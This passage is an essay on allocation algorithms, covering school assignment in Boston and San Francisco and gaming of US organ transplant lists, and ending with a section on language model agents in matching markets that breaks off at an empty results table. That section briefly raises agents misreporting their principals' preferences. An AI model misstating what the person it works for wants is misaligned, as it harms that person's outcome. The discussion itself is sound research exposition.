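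Filling reserved seats first therefore guarantees a minimum number of neighbourhood children, so it matters only when the lottery alone would admit fewer. Filling them last adds neighbourhood children to those the lottery has already admitted. Someone told that half the seats had neighbourhood priority would probably expect a result halfway between no priority and full priority, which in this example is three children.

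Boston filled the reserved seats first. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023), written by one of the economists who uncovered the problem, calls the result a "de facto elimination" of neighbourhood priority that lasted from 2005 to 2013. Once the effect became public, the city could have reversed the order and restored the compromise, but it abolished the priority instead.

The mistake didn't necessarily make the assignments less fair. Neighbourhood priority tends to help families who can afford to live near good schools, and in the example the mistake gives a seat to child 4, from another neighbourhood, instead of child 5. But the School Committee had never voted for that result. Supporters of neighbourhood schools couldn't object because they thought they had won half the seats and didn't know otherwise.

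### What San Francisco's algorithm was meant to do

San Francisco is a better test of whether an algorithm can serve wider purposes, because the district wrote its goals down. The policy that took effect in 2011 was meant to "reverse the trend of racial isolation", give children fair access to opportunities, and be transparent. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. Priority went first to siblings of current students, then to children from the fifth of census tracts with the lowest test scores, and then to children from the area around the school.

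In December 2018 the Board of Education concluded that segregation had increased under this system. It voted unanimously to develop a new one, though the school district said the old rules would stay in place for the time being (SFUSD, 2018).

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) compares the district's policy documents with 13 interviews with parents, 128 Reddit posts by people who had used the system, and the 4,594 kindergarten applications for 2017 to investigate why the system had failed. The applications cover the whole city, but of the 12 interviewed parents who gave details about themselves, only one had a low income, none identified as Black, and all lived in households where someone had a bachelor's degree. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how confusing the process was for educated parents than of what it was like for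 the families the policy was most meant to help.

Judged by preferences alone, the priority for children from low-scoring areas worked very well. In 2017, 96 percent of them got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other applicants. But they enrolled in schools where an average of 45 percent of third-graders met the state's English standards, compared with 57 percent at other children's schools. The average for schools in their own neighbourhoods was about 32 percent, so the priority did help them reach higher-scoring schools, but only schools they had listed.

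### Information, travel and distrust

The parents in the study found it hard to learn about 72 schools. One compared the school tours to a full-time job, and several struggled to find clear information online. On average, families with priority for living in a low-scoring area listed 5.5 schools, and other families listed 11.6. White families listed an average of 16.5.

In San Francisco in 2018–19, Black applicants listed an average of 3.4 programmes and white applicants 15.9. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may reflect strategic behaviour by more privileged families. Another possible explanation is that some families have priority, and a family with a 96 percent chance of its first choice has little reason to list ten more schools. But in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues found that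 the differences between racial and income groups remained after they took this priority into account. A long list isn't gaming in itself, but a family that knows about only three schools has fewer chances of a place it wants.

Travel also shaped the lists. The district guaranteed a school bus only to the roughly 2.7 percent of students who qualified through special education. A parent without a car said it would be impossible to drag a kindergartner with special needs uphill in the rain to a suggested school. For a family like this, the right to apply across the city may add few schools it can use. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council also warned that Black students faced racism in racially diverse classrooms, which might make a school with better test scores less attractive.

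None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Most people called it "the lottery", although chance only broke ties between children with the same priority. One parent said that "it could be bingo in the background for all I know". Parents gave each other contradictory advice, such as to list as many schools as possible or to list only two.

Robertson and colleagues treat this strategising as a misunderstanding because they describe the algorithm as strategy-proof. Allman and colleagues, who worked with the district, report that it wasn't. From 2010 to 2018 the district used its own version of top trading cycles, which chose trades to maximise the number of students who improved their assignment, so students could sometimes gain by submitting a false list. The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on the researchers' advice. Parents who suspected before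 then that others could game the system were right, even if much of the advice they shared was useless.

It is hard to say how much of the segregation the algorithm caused. Segregation rose after 2011, but the city was also gentrifying, and nearly 20 percent of families who applied chose private or charter schools instead. But many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, which suggests that choice added to the effect of housing. The algorithm gave many families the schools they asked for, and those requests were themselves segregated. According to the San Francisco Public Press article *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate*, almost three quarters of children got one of their choices while the district missed its main goal.

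### What a ranked list can't record

Robertson and Salehi question three assumptions behind the use of ranked lists: that families have fixed preferences, that a ranking captures everything they value, and that combining the rankings produces what is best for the community. A family can tell the district which schools it prefers, but not why. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted better programmes in neglected neighbourhoods so that children wouldn't have to leave them, but a parent who agrees can't express that by ranking existing schools.

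Preference lists can also produce a result nobody wants, even if every family is honest and well informed. Suppose a town has two schools, Hill and Bay, with 50 seats each. Fifty richer families live near Hill and 50 poorer families live near Bay. Each family values the nearer school at 6 and the other at 4. Either school would be worth 5 more to every family if it had equal numbers of richer and poorer children.

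One child barely changes the mix at a school, so every family does best to rank its nearer school first. Every family gets its first choice, both schools are completely segregated, and each family gets a value of 6. If the district instead sent half of each group to the other school, families whose children stayed would get 11 and families whose children moved would get 9. Every family would be better off, but no family could achieve this by changing its own ranking.

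The usual guarantee of efficiency doesn't apply here, because it assumes families care only about which school their child attends, not who else goes there. The example also assumes that families want mixed schools. Some advantaged parents in San Francisco said their peers strongly preferred a few schools seen as the best, which often had more white and well-off children. If that is what families want, a district can integrate its schools only by overriding some of their choices.

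Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight features such as distance or language programmes and comment on the order of the priorities, and holding public discussions about the trade-offs. They didn't test these ideas. Someone would still have to choose the features, and families might exaggerate how much they cared about some of them. People may also not know what they want until they see what is possible. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, note that people in San Francisco struggled to state their preferences about school zones before seeing realistic maps.

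### Dividing the city into zones

The district's new approach was to limit which schools each family could choose. Allman and colleagues, a team based at Stanford University, built software to divide the city into zones, each containing several schools. It worked with the 58 existing attendance areas. Let x(j,z) equal 1 if area j belongs to zone z and 0 if it doesn't, let c(j) be the number of seats in the area, and let n(j) be the number of students living there. The software then solves:

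maximise y, such that Σ (c(j) − n(j))·x(j,z) ≥ y for every zone z, where the sum covers all areas j.

The sum is the number of spare seats in a zone, so the software makes the zone with the fewest spare seats as well supplied as possible. Diversity enters as a constraint. Let a(j) be the share of students in area j who qualify for free or cheaper school meals, a common measure of poverty, and let A be the average for the district. Every zone must satisfy:

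δ·A ≤ Σ a(j)·n(j)·x(j,z) / Σ n(j)·x(j,z) ≤ Δ·A.

The fraction is the poverty rate among students living in the zone, and officials choose the limits δ and Δ. Other constraints keep each zone in one piece and limit how far it spreads. This stage does not use families' rankings.

A mixed zone can still contain segregated schools, because families choose among the schools inside it. Zones with four to six schools were generally too small to overcome segregated housing. In zones with nine to eleven schools, children travelled further and families' choices separated them again. The team chose nine zones with about six to eight schools each. It also tested reserves, which set aside seats at each school for children from three types of neighbourhood in proportion to their numbers in the zone.

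To predict the results, the researchers estimated how families would rank schools under new rules, using lists from 2014 to 2018. In their model, the chance that a family likes programme p best is

e^u(p) / Σ e^u(q), where the sum covers all the programmes q it could choose.

Here u(p) is a score that depends on distance, language, siblings and the school's general popularity. They applied the model to 4,772 kindergarten applicants from 2018–19 and averaged the results over 100 lotteries. The "citywide priorities" policy in the table keeps choice across the city but gives more weight to disadvantage.

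| Result | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school, miles | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Children at one of their top three programmes | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

Zones alone did little for diversity, and most of the improvement came from the reserves. Citywide priorities did just as well on diversity and preserved more choice, but they made children travel half a mile further on average and made admission much less predictable. For the average child, admission to 40 percent of general programmes depended on a random draw, compared with 9 percent under zones with reserves.

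The averages hide a difference between the groups the policy was meant to help. With zones and reserves, the share of Latino children in high-poverty schools fell from 29 to 9 percent, but the share of Black children fell only from 26 to 20 percent. Citywide priorities lowered the share to 9 percent for Black children and 11 percent for Latino children. Black children also lost the most choice under zones with reserves. The share who got one of their top three programmes fell from 94 to 57 percent.

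The board chose zones with reserves in December 2020. It had named diversity, proximity and predictability as its goals, with diversity the most important, but had not included choice. This reverses the situation Hitzig describes, since the district was willing to sacrifice the economists' usual measure of success. Yet Allman and colleagues report that Black, Latino, Pacific Islander and low-income families had told the district they worried about losing choice.

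The simulations also assume that families' tastes stay the same and that nobody leaves the public schools because of the new rules. A similar assumption had been disputed a few years earlier, when some San Francisco school board members proposed changing the priorities. Matt Kasman, a Stanford doctoral student, found in simulations that the change would slightly increase racial isolation. San Francisco Public Press' *School board stalls on effort to address racial isolation* reports that Rachel Norton, a board member who co-wrote the proposal, gave the result little weight because parents might choose differently under new rules. That is a fair objection to any such simulation, including the one behind the zones. If better-off families left in large numbers, the schools could end up less diverse than the table suggests.

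### From zones to neighbourhood schools

San Francisco never put the zones into practice. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021) gave 2023–24 as the starting year, but the district later postponed the change to 2025–26. SFUSD's *Implementation Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Schools is Extended* (2022) attributes the delay to the complexity of drawing the maps. The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* also cites the pandemic and an abandoned plan to close schools. By April 2025 the district had dropped its latest target, 2026–27, without setting a new one, according to SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025).

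On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction, voting 5–2 to develop a system that guarantees every child a place at a school near home. SFUSD (2026) says families will still be able to apply to citywide options, such as language programmes and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. The board plans to take its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new rules would begin with children who enrol in 2028–29. Until then, families continue to rank schools across the city. Voters were due to fill three board seats in November 2026 (Boehm, 2026, *Meet the S.F. school board candidates*), so the board's membership may have changed by the final vote.

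San Francisco's move toward neighbourhood-based enrolment went against what many parents had asked for. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports broad support among parents for keeping the right to apply to any school. Superintendent Maria Su argued that families shouldn't have to "roll the dice" or leave their neighbourhood to find a good school. *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that some families wanted the district to slow down because the options didn't address inequities in underserved neighbourhoods.

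The new plan would clearly improve predictability and proximity, two of the three goals from 2020, but it might not improve diversity, the third. In a city with segregated housing, neighbourhood schools will tend to be segregated unless the district draws the boundaries to prevent it, and staff haven't yet drawn them. Allman and colleagues had tested a milder version, in which children started with a place at their neighbourhood school and could apply elsewhere, but dropped it early because it showed no improvement in diversity. Much now depends on whether the district delivers the investment it has promised for every neighbourhood's schools, starting with the most underserved. That promise is close to what the African American Parent Advisory Council had asked for.

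Less than three weeks after the vote, the Stanford team published a new version of its study, in which no policy did best on every goal. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, quotes the study's abstract, which reports that citywide choice with reserves and a priority based on distance could reduce segregation even further than zones with reserves, but would be less predictable.

### Priorities, housing and minimalist market design

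Economists can reply that deferred acceptance doesn't force a district to ignore integration. Priorities and reserves let it pursue other goals while families still submit honest lists. In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) simulated new priorities for kindergarten applicants in Oakland. In their simulations, giving low-income children priority at schools with many high-income students substantially reduced segregation and barely changed how many children stayed in the district. It also didn't have to reduce the overall share of children offered a school they preferred.

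This is strong evidence that the algorithm itself doesn't rule out integration. But a priority helps only children who apply, as the results from San Francisco's low-scoring areas show. It also has to identify the right children. San Francisco couldn't legally use individual students' characteristics such as race, so it relied on where they lived. In a gentrifying neighbourhood, this can give priority to a well-off family that has just moved in.

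A different defence is that housing and unequal schools cause most of the harm, and no assignment rule can create a good school. Levinson's figures for Boston support this. The nine neighbourhoods with child poverty below 20 percent had about 15,800 children under ten and 15 high-quality schools, meaning schools in the top half for test scores, or roughly 1,050 children per school. The twelve poorer neighbourhoods had 43,500 children and 22 such schools, or roughly 1,980 per school. Test scores are a rough measure of quality because they partly reflect family income, but the difference is large.

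The assignment rule still affects who gets into the good schools that exist. Levinson compares the options for children at two Boston addresses under the Home-Based Plan. A child in middle-class West Roxbury could apply for 339 kindergarten places at high-quality schools, while a child in poorer Dorchester could apply for 268 and lived in an area with three times as many young children per square mile. Levinson didn't yet have data on who got in, so these figures only predict unequal chances.

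Levinson argues that the plan favours middle-class families to keep them in the public system, where their money and influence might help create more good schools. Levinson calls this "pandering" and asks whether it can be justified. If it works, poorer children may eventually have more good schools to choose from, but in the meantime they have a worse chance of getting into the existing ones. The district has to choose how much to favour each group, even if it never says so.

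Sönmez addresses neglected goals with a method called minimalist market design. The designer first finds out what an institution's decision makers and other stakeholders want it to achieve, often by studying its history, and then checks whether the existing rules meet those aims. If they don't, the designer looks for the flaw responsible and changes only that. Sönmez compares the method to minimally invasive surgery and credits it with several reforms, including the reserve systems that 15 American states used to allocate COVID-19 vaccines.

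This method would narrow Hitzig's gap, because the aims come from the people involved rather than from economic theory. Boston's walk zones are an almost perfect case for it. The city had a stated compromise that one detail of the software kept from taking effect, and reversing the order in which seats were filled would have fixed this without changing anything else. But once people understood what the compromise would mean in practice, the city no longer wanted it.

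In San Francisco, a minimalist designer would first have to decide whose aims to follow. The board put diversity first in 2020, many parents wanted to keep citywide choice, and in 2026 the board chose neighbourhood schools. Minimalist design also stays as close as possible to existing policy goals, so it offers little help to families who think those goals are unfair.

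## How waiting-list rules and performance measures change what hospitals do

Drift is easier to see in the American waiting lists for organs from deceased donors than in San Francisco's schools, because regulators changed transplant rules and performance measures on known dates. National records show what doctors and hospitals did before and after each change.

### The ranked list and who acts on it

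More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. When one becomes available, an algorithm finds and ranks compatible patients, giving priority to those who are sicker, have waited longer or are closer. One of 55 nonprofit organ procurement organisations recovers the organ and should then offer it to patients in that order. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that this happens about 200 times a day.

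An organ offer goes to the patient's transplant centre, not directly to the patient. For a kidney, the centre has an hour to answer and doesn't have to tell the patient if it refuses (Ng 2024, *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*). So the algorithm only ranks patients. Doctors can change a patient's rank by changing the treatment, procurement organisations can depart from the list, and centres can refuse offers.

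### Balloon pumps after the 2018 heart rules

Until October 2018, the heart list had three broad tiers, and most patients were in the top one. The new rules created six tiers tied closely to the devices keeping patients alive. A patient on an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help a weak heart, now goes into the second tier. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, stable patients whose implanted pumps let them live at home lost priority.

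After the allocation rules changed in 2018, the share of heart recipients who had been on a balloon pump rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, cite this as evidence of a "device game", in which doctors choose a device partly to raise a patient's rank. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* found that use of the pump had grown only slightly before the change and jumped after it. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions other advantages of the pump, such as being easy to use and letting some patients walk around while they wait, but neither was new in 2018.

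Some of the increase would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment, because the figures cover people who received hearts and the new rules sent more hearts to people on balloon pumps. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital cardiomyopathies* provides better evidence because it followed patients with these less common heart conditions from listing to transplant. Most joined the list in the fourth tier but were in the second when they received a heart, apparently because doctors had put them on balloon pumps.

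The pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs, and longer use is associated with bleeding. Many doctors have since switched to a newer type of pump, but Anagnostides and colleagues say the incentive remains.

Centres can also game waiting time by listing patients early to build it up. This hurts patients who become sick suddenly. Among heart candidates in the most urgent tier who died waiting, nearly 14 percent died within a week of listing.

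### Why moving the cut-off may not help

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A participant alters a feature that an algorithm uses whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Let x be a patient's true urgency, x′ the urgency that the algorithm sees after treatment, b the value of getting priority, and c(x, x′) the cost of the change, including the medical risk. Let f(x′) equal 1 if the patient gets priority and 0 if not. The doctor chooses x′ to maximise

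b·f(x′) − c(x, x′).

If priority starts at a cut-off t, a doctor whose patient falls short will change the treatment when b > c(x, t).

Suppose urgency runs from 0 to 10, patients at 7 or above should get priority, and priority is worth 7. Doctors at Eastside hospital use devices readily and weigh the drawback of each extra point of apparent urgency at 2, so they will add up to three points. Doctors at Westside are more cautious and weigh the drawback at 10 per point, so they never add any. Eastside has patients with true urgency of 9 and 6, and Westside has patients at 8 and 5.

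| Cut-off | True urgency of patients who get priority | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9, 8, 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 9, 8, 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9, 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

No cut-off classifies all four patients correctly. Eastside can make its patient with a score of 6 look like a 9, while Westside's patient with an 8 stays at 8. Any cut-off high enough to exclude the Eastside patient therefore also excludes the Westside patient, whose doctors didn't game the score.

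If each point cost 2 at both hospitals, a cut-off of 10 would sort the patients correctly. But the two urgent patients would need extra devices just to get the priority they deserved.

A continuous score, which the lung list already uses, removes the sudden jump in priority at the edge of a tier. Doctors can still gain by adding points when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying more on features that doctors can't easily change, and training models to account for how doctors are likely to respond.

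### Audits and the clinicians' reply

Another of their recommendations is to audit a random sample of cases and penalise a centre when a board finds that it can't justify a device clinically. If auditors check a share q of cases and the penalty is F, gaming stops paying once

b < c + qF.

This assumes that an audit always catches gaming and that the hospital keeps the benefit even when caught, since nobody can take back a transplanted heart. With a cut-off of 7, Eastside gains 7 − 2 = 5 by upgrading its less urgent patient. If auditors check one case in ten, the penalty must exceed 50. If they also recognise gaming in only half of the cases they check, it must exceed 100. A few audits can deter a lot of gaming only if the penalties are large, but large penalties could also discourage doctors from using a pump that a patient needs.

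Clinicians can reply that much of this isn't gaming. The tiers are a crude measure of urgency, and an experienced doctor may notice signs of decline that the algorithm doesn't record. Eastside's patient might be a 6 on paper but an 8 in reality, in which case using the pump corrects the mistake. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge this argument and accept that removing doctors' discretion could leave unusual patients worse off.

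The clinicians' account fits patients with less common heart conditions well. The new tiers depended heavily on devices that don't generally help these patients, so the rules may have understated how urgently they needed a heart. After the change, more patients with restrictive or congenital disease received transplants, and short-term results did not worsen. But the rules already allowed exceptions for these conditions, and doctors seem to have used balloon pumps instead. Even if a patient deserves higher priority, using a pump to obtain it is a poor solution because it exposes the patient to the device's risks. Auditors would therefore need to check how urgent the patient's need really was, as well as whether the paperwork supported the pump.

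### Kidneys that skip the list

In 2020, while Congress was criticising procurement organisations for letting organs go to waste, regulators decided to grade the organisations and, from 2026, drop the worst performers. The organisations then recovered more organs, including more from older and sicker donors. They also began making many more "open offers", in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients.

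Anagnostides and colleagues cite a rise in the share of kidneys placed out of sequence, from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 328 such transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants. The organisations also first departed from the official order much earlier in the list, at a median of 466th place in 2020 and 29th in 2024.

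In 2024, Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, was at the top of the list for a donated kidney, but it went to a man 3,557 places below him. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours, and a kidney can last up to 48 hours on a pump.

Procurement organisations say they skip patients on the waiting list to avoid wasting organs that hospitals keep refusing. Yu and colleagues tested this claim using 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor should be of similar quality, so if a hospital accepted one in sequence, poor quality is a less convincing reason for placing the other out of sequence.

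| Median or share | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Distance travelled, nautical miles | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |

Only 14 percent of donors' second kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the first, even though that hospital had already shown it would take an organ from the same donor. Survival was similar for the two groups of recipients. The route that was meant to be faster took longer, and it helped people who had spent less time on dialysis.

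The comparison can't rule out damage to one kidney, because the national data don't record it. Right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because of their shorter vein, made up 58 percent of those placed out of sequence. A hospital might also refuse a second kidney because it doesn't want to take the same risk twice.

Besides the closer scrutiny, new rules in March 2021 opened kidney offers to hospitals within 250 nautical miles. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation Since Implementation of Kidney Allocation System 250* links this change to more offers and longer placement times. The rules came soon after the new grades, so the timing of the increase can't be used to separate their effects. Money may also have mattered, because procurement organisations receive a set fee per organ and save on staff if they place it quickly.

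In 2024, about 20 percent of all organs were placed out of sequence. Federal officials demanded more oversight in 2025 and launched a public dashboard that August. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives a rate of 15.2 percent for June 2025, and Anagnostides and colleagues report 9 percent by early 2026. OPTN (2026) credits oversight for the decline. The speed of the decline suggests that much of the skipping had been a choice.

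Earlier oversight had few consequences. A national committee reviewed cases of skipped patients and closed more than 99.5 percent of those cases without action. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* says that the monthly reviews didn't lead to meaningful action and that a dashboard and compliance reports have replaced them. In the audit formula, q was high but F was close to zero.

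Some of the fall could also reflect how organisations record offers. HRSA (2025) raised concerns about open offers in which a hospital gives an organ to a backup patient and the procurement organisation changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". Anagnostides and colleagues want fixed triggers for departing from the list order, such as how long an organ has been without blood flow, and open offers that go to every centre within a set distance. By April 2026 the OPTN had drafted criteria for an expedited kidney pathway and a standard definition of an offer, but parts of the wider plan were in development or on hold.

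It remains unclear how many organs were saved by skipping patients on the waiting list. More organs were wasted as skipping increased, but procurement organisations were also recovering riskier organs, which are harder to place. In 2025, as skipping fell, hospitals and procurement organisations discarded fewer kidneys, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). The number of deceased kidney donors also fell that year, from 15,937 to 15,274, after thousands of people left donor registries amid reports of misconduct in the transplant system.

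### Refusing risky organs and delisting dying patients

Procurement organisations' complaint about refusals has some support. From 2007, a kidney centre could lose its Medicare certification if too many patients died within a year of their transplant. Medicare flagged a centre when

O/E > 1.5

and the excess was statistically significant. O is the number of deaths, and E is the number that a statistical model predicts for the same patients and kidneys. Patients who died waiting didn't count.

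Ng used offers from 2003 to 2012 to compare how centres with the same ratio behaved before and after the rule, with centres far below the threshold as a control group. Centres at the threshold became 22 percent less likely to accept a kidney for a given patient. They became especially reluctant to do riskier transplants, probably because the model didn't fully adjust for the risk.

Small centres also cut back more than large ones. Two extra deaths would raise the ratio to 2 at a centre that expects two deaths, while a centre that expects 20 would need 11 extra deaths to pass 1.5. The significance test wouldn't flag the small centre in this example, but Ng reports that surgeons didn't follow that test closely because they lacked other centres' data.

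Ng found little change in one-year mortality among all patients who had received a kidney offer, which suggests that the rule mostly changed who got transplants. Ng's study is the strongest evidence that performance measures cause refusals, though it is a working paper about an older rule. Centres' public ratings now also cover deaths on the waiting list and how quickly patients get transplants. But the American Society of Nephrology still warns that small changes in one-year survival can affect programmes' standing and make them cautious, because most have rates above 90 percent.

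The evidence is weaker for hearts. Anagnostides and colleagues found a small rise in acceptances each May, just after a reporting period closes in April. Centres may be putting off risky operations until the next period, but the researchers say a causal study would be needed to establish this.

There is even less evidence that centres delist dying patients to protect their ratings. About 20 percent of heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centres described more than a third of these removals as too sick and put nearly a third under "Other". A centre has a motive to remove a patient before a death counts against it, but some patients do become too sick for surgery, and these figures don't separate those removals from any made to protect ratings.

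Patients at a hospital that is cautious about accepting organs can sometimes seek a transplant elsewhere. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes Katherine Screws, who learned how hospitals differ in the organs they accept, moved to one across the country and got an intestine within weeks. Others join several hospitals' lists at once. About 2 percent of heart candidates did this, and 80 percent of them got a heart, compared with 73 percent of the rest. Extra evaluations and travel cost money, so part of the difference may be because these candidates were wealthier.

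### Medicare's payments for more transplants

Medicare is now testing the opposite incentive. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model began in July 2025 and will run for six years. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medicare is experimenting with how it pays for kidney transplants* explains that 103 randomly selected hospitals have to take part, while the others serve as a comparison group. Each participating hospital can earn up to 60 points for the number of transplants it performs relative to a target, up to 20 for accepting organ offers and up to 20 for how long transplanted kidneys survive.

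A hospital that scores above 60 receives

(score − 60)/40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants.

A hospital with full marks for volume and acceptance would score 80 even if it earned nothing for quality. With that score and 50 Medicare transplants, it would get $375,000. Hospitals with low scores owe Medicare at most $2,000 per Medicare patient. The American Hospital Association warned that the model could encourage poor matches, though hospitals still have reason to protect their survival ratings.

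Reducing inequity was one of the model's stated aims. The original proposal gave hospitals extra credit for transplants to low-income patients and required them to submit a plan for reducing health disparities. The 2024 final rule dropped the extra credit and made the plans voluntary. The 2026 revision removed the plans altogether. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, cited an executive order against diversity programmes and the time the plans took. Because hospitals get no extra credit for treating low-income patients, they can earn the full payment by adding whichever transplants are easiest.

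Other changes in the revision, which took effect in July 2026, address the incentives to refuse or delist patients. Medicare now adjusts the survival score for the risks of each patient and donor, so difficult transplants should lower a hospital's score less. Hospitals must also keep their published criteria for joining the waiting list up to date, and tell Medicare patients within 10 days if they become ineligible for organ offers. Medicare also raised the minimum for including a hospital from 11 to 15 adult transplants in each baseline year, and extended the payments to patients in private Medicare Advantage plans.

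### Choosing the weights by pairwise comparison

Since 2023, the lung list has ranked patients by a weighted sum of factors such as urgency, expected survival and distance from the donor. A similar score for hearts is in development. To help set the weights, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two factors at a time and say which matters more if all else is equal. In the standard version, they also say by how much. Someone who thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival and six times as much as distance would give the three factors weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

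The public surveys for kidney exchange asked people to choose between patients they had no connection to, but anyone can take part in the OPTN's exercises, including surgeons and patients who stand to gain from the result. For example, a small rural centre benefits if organs travel further, while a centre in a large city benefits if they stay close to the donor.

Suppose ten people set the weight on distance by averaging their answers. Nine want 10 percent, and the tenth, from a city hospital, wants 20 percent. If everyone answers honestly, the weight is 11 percent. If the tenth person asks for 90 percent instead, it rises to 18 percent, much closer to the 20 that person wants. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any reasonable voting rule for choosing among three or more options will sometimes reward a dishonest vote.

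Anagnostides and colleagues don't show that anyone answered this way. They point to a tentative survey on heart allocation that gave 13.9 percent of the weight to whether a patient had once donated an organ, which has no bearing on how urgently the patient needs a heart. But people may sincerely want to reward donors, and doing so could encourage more donation. The researchers would rather ask people about their goals and have software find the weights that best achieve them. That would spare people some difficult calculations, though they could also exaggerate their goals.

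Federal officials found that out-of-sequence lung placements had risen after the new score was introduced. In response, the OPTN's board voted in November 2025 to give more weight to placing lungs nearby. The new weights, listed in HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, took effect in May 2026. They raised placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent of the score and reduced the other factors proportionally.

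In an invented case, a distant patient has 48 of the 90 points for medical need and access and 3 of the 10 for placement, while a nearby patient has 42 and 8. The distant patient leads by 51 to 50 under these old weights. Under the new weights of 85 and 15, if each patient keeps the same share of the available points in each category, the nearby patient leads by 51.7 to 49.8.

The OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote that modelling had predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match. They also argued that skipping had largely resolved itself for lungs. Procurement organisations had departed from the list, and the board responded by changing the list to better match what those organisations found easy. HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance, but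 says the change won't eliminate skipping.

One public commenter, Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, first criticised the new weights and then partly changed his mind. He argued that giving placement efficiency more weight might make hospitals less inclined to list extremely ill patients and keep them on the list. He wrote that deaths on the list could rise at first, but more patients might eventually get lungs before they became desperately ill.

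## How language model agents behave in matching markets

Doctors, hospitals and parents have had to work out for themselves how to get a better result from an allocation algorithm. They can now give some of this work to a language model agent, a program that uses a model like the ones behind ChatGPT to report information or negotiate for a person or institution. Economists call that person or institution the agent's principal.

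### What changes when a family or hospital delegates

Boston's West Zone Parents Group held meetings to work out which schools were safe second choices. A language model agent could give similar advice to any family with a phone. Under the Boston mechanism, this might even make assignments fairer if every family had a good agent. If only some families had one, the rest would be in the same position as the honest families in Pathak and Sönmez's theorem.

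Hospitals could also benefit from using agents. Ashlagi and colleagues' looser version of Mix and Match depends on hospitals being unable to predict when withholding pairs will help them. An agent that simulated each match run in advance could predict this better, though it would still have to estimate what other hospitals had submitted.

An agent may also misjudge what its principal wants. Under deferred acceptance, a list that misstates a family's preferences, whether by mistake or on purpose, can leave the family with a worse result than an accurate list would, but never a better one.

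Finally, many participants may rely on the same model and get the same advice. Suppose three equally good university programmes have 40 places each, and 120 students can list two programmes each. If a chatbot tells all of them to list the first programme and then the second, 40 students get no place and the third programme stays empty. If it instead divides the first choices equally among the three programmes, every student gets their first choice. If students could list all three programmes, everyone would get a place even with identical advice.

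### Five mechanisms and two kinds of negotiation

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how agents behave in matching markets with five proposers and five receivers, each of whom could have only one partner. All the agents knew everyone's preferences and priorities. The researchers chose full information because it makes misreporting easiest, so it should be the hardest test for a mechanism.

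The researchers compared five mechanisms with two forms of free negotiation, each in three settings: job seekers and companies, students and high schools, and parents and nurseries. They used five sets of preferences, three of them from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment with people. The agents used either OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting at "none", or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran 100 trials of each of the 210 configurations, for a total of 21,000 markets.

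Under a mechanism, each proposer submitted one ranked list and an algorithm determined the matches. In the negotiations, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. The passive version paired proposers and receivers at random in each round, while the active version let proposers choose whom to contact. Once a receiver accepted a proposer's application, both left the market.

The table shows the share of markets with stable and efficient results, and the share of proposers whose list exactly matched their true preferences. Efficiency here counts only the proposers' preferences.

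| Market | Stable | Efficient | Honest lists |
|---|---|---|---|
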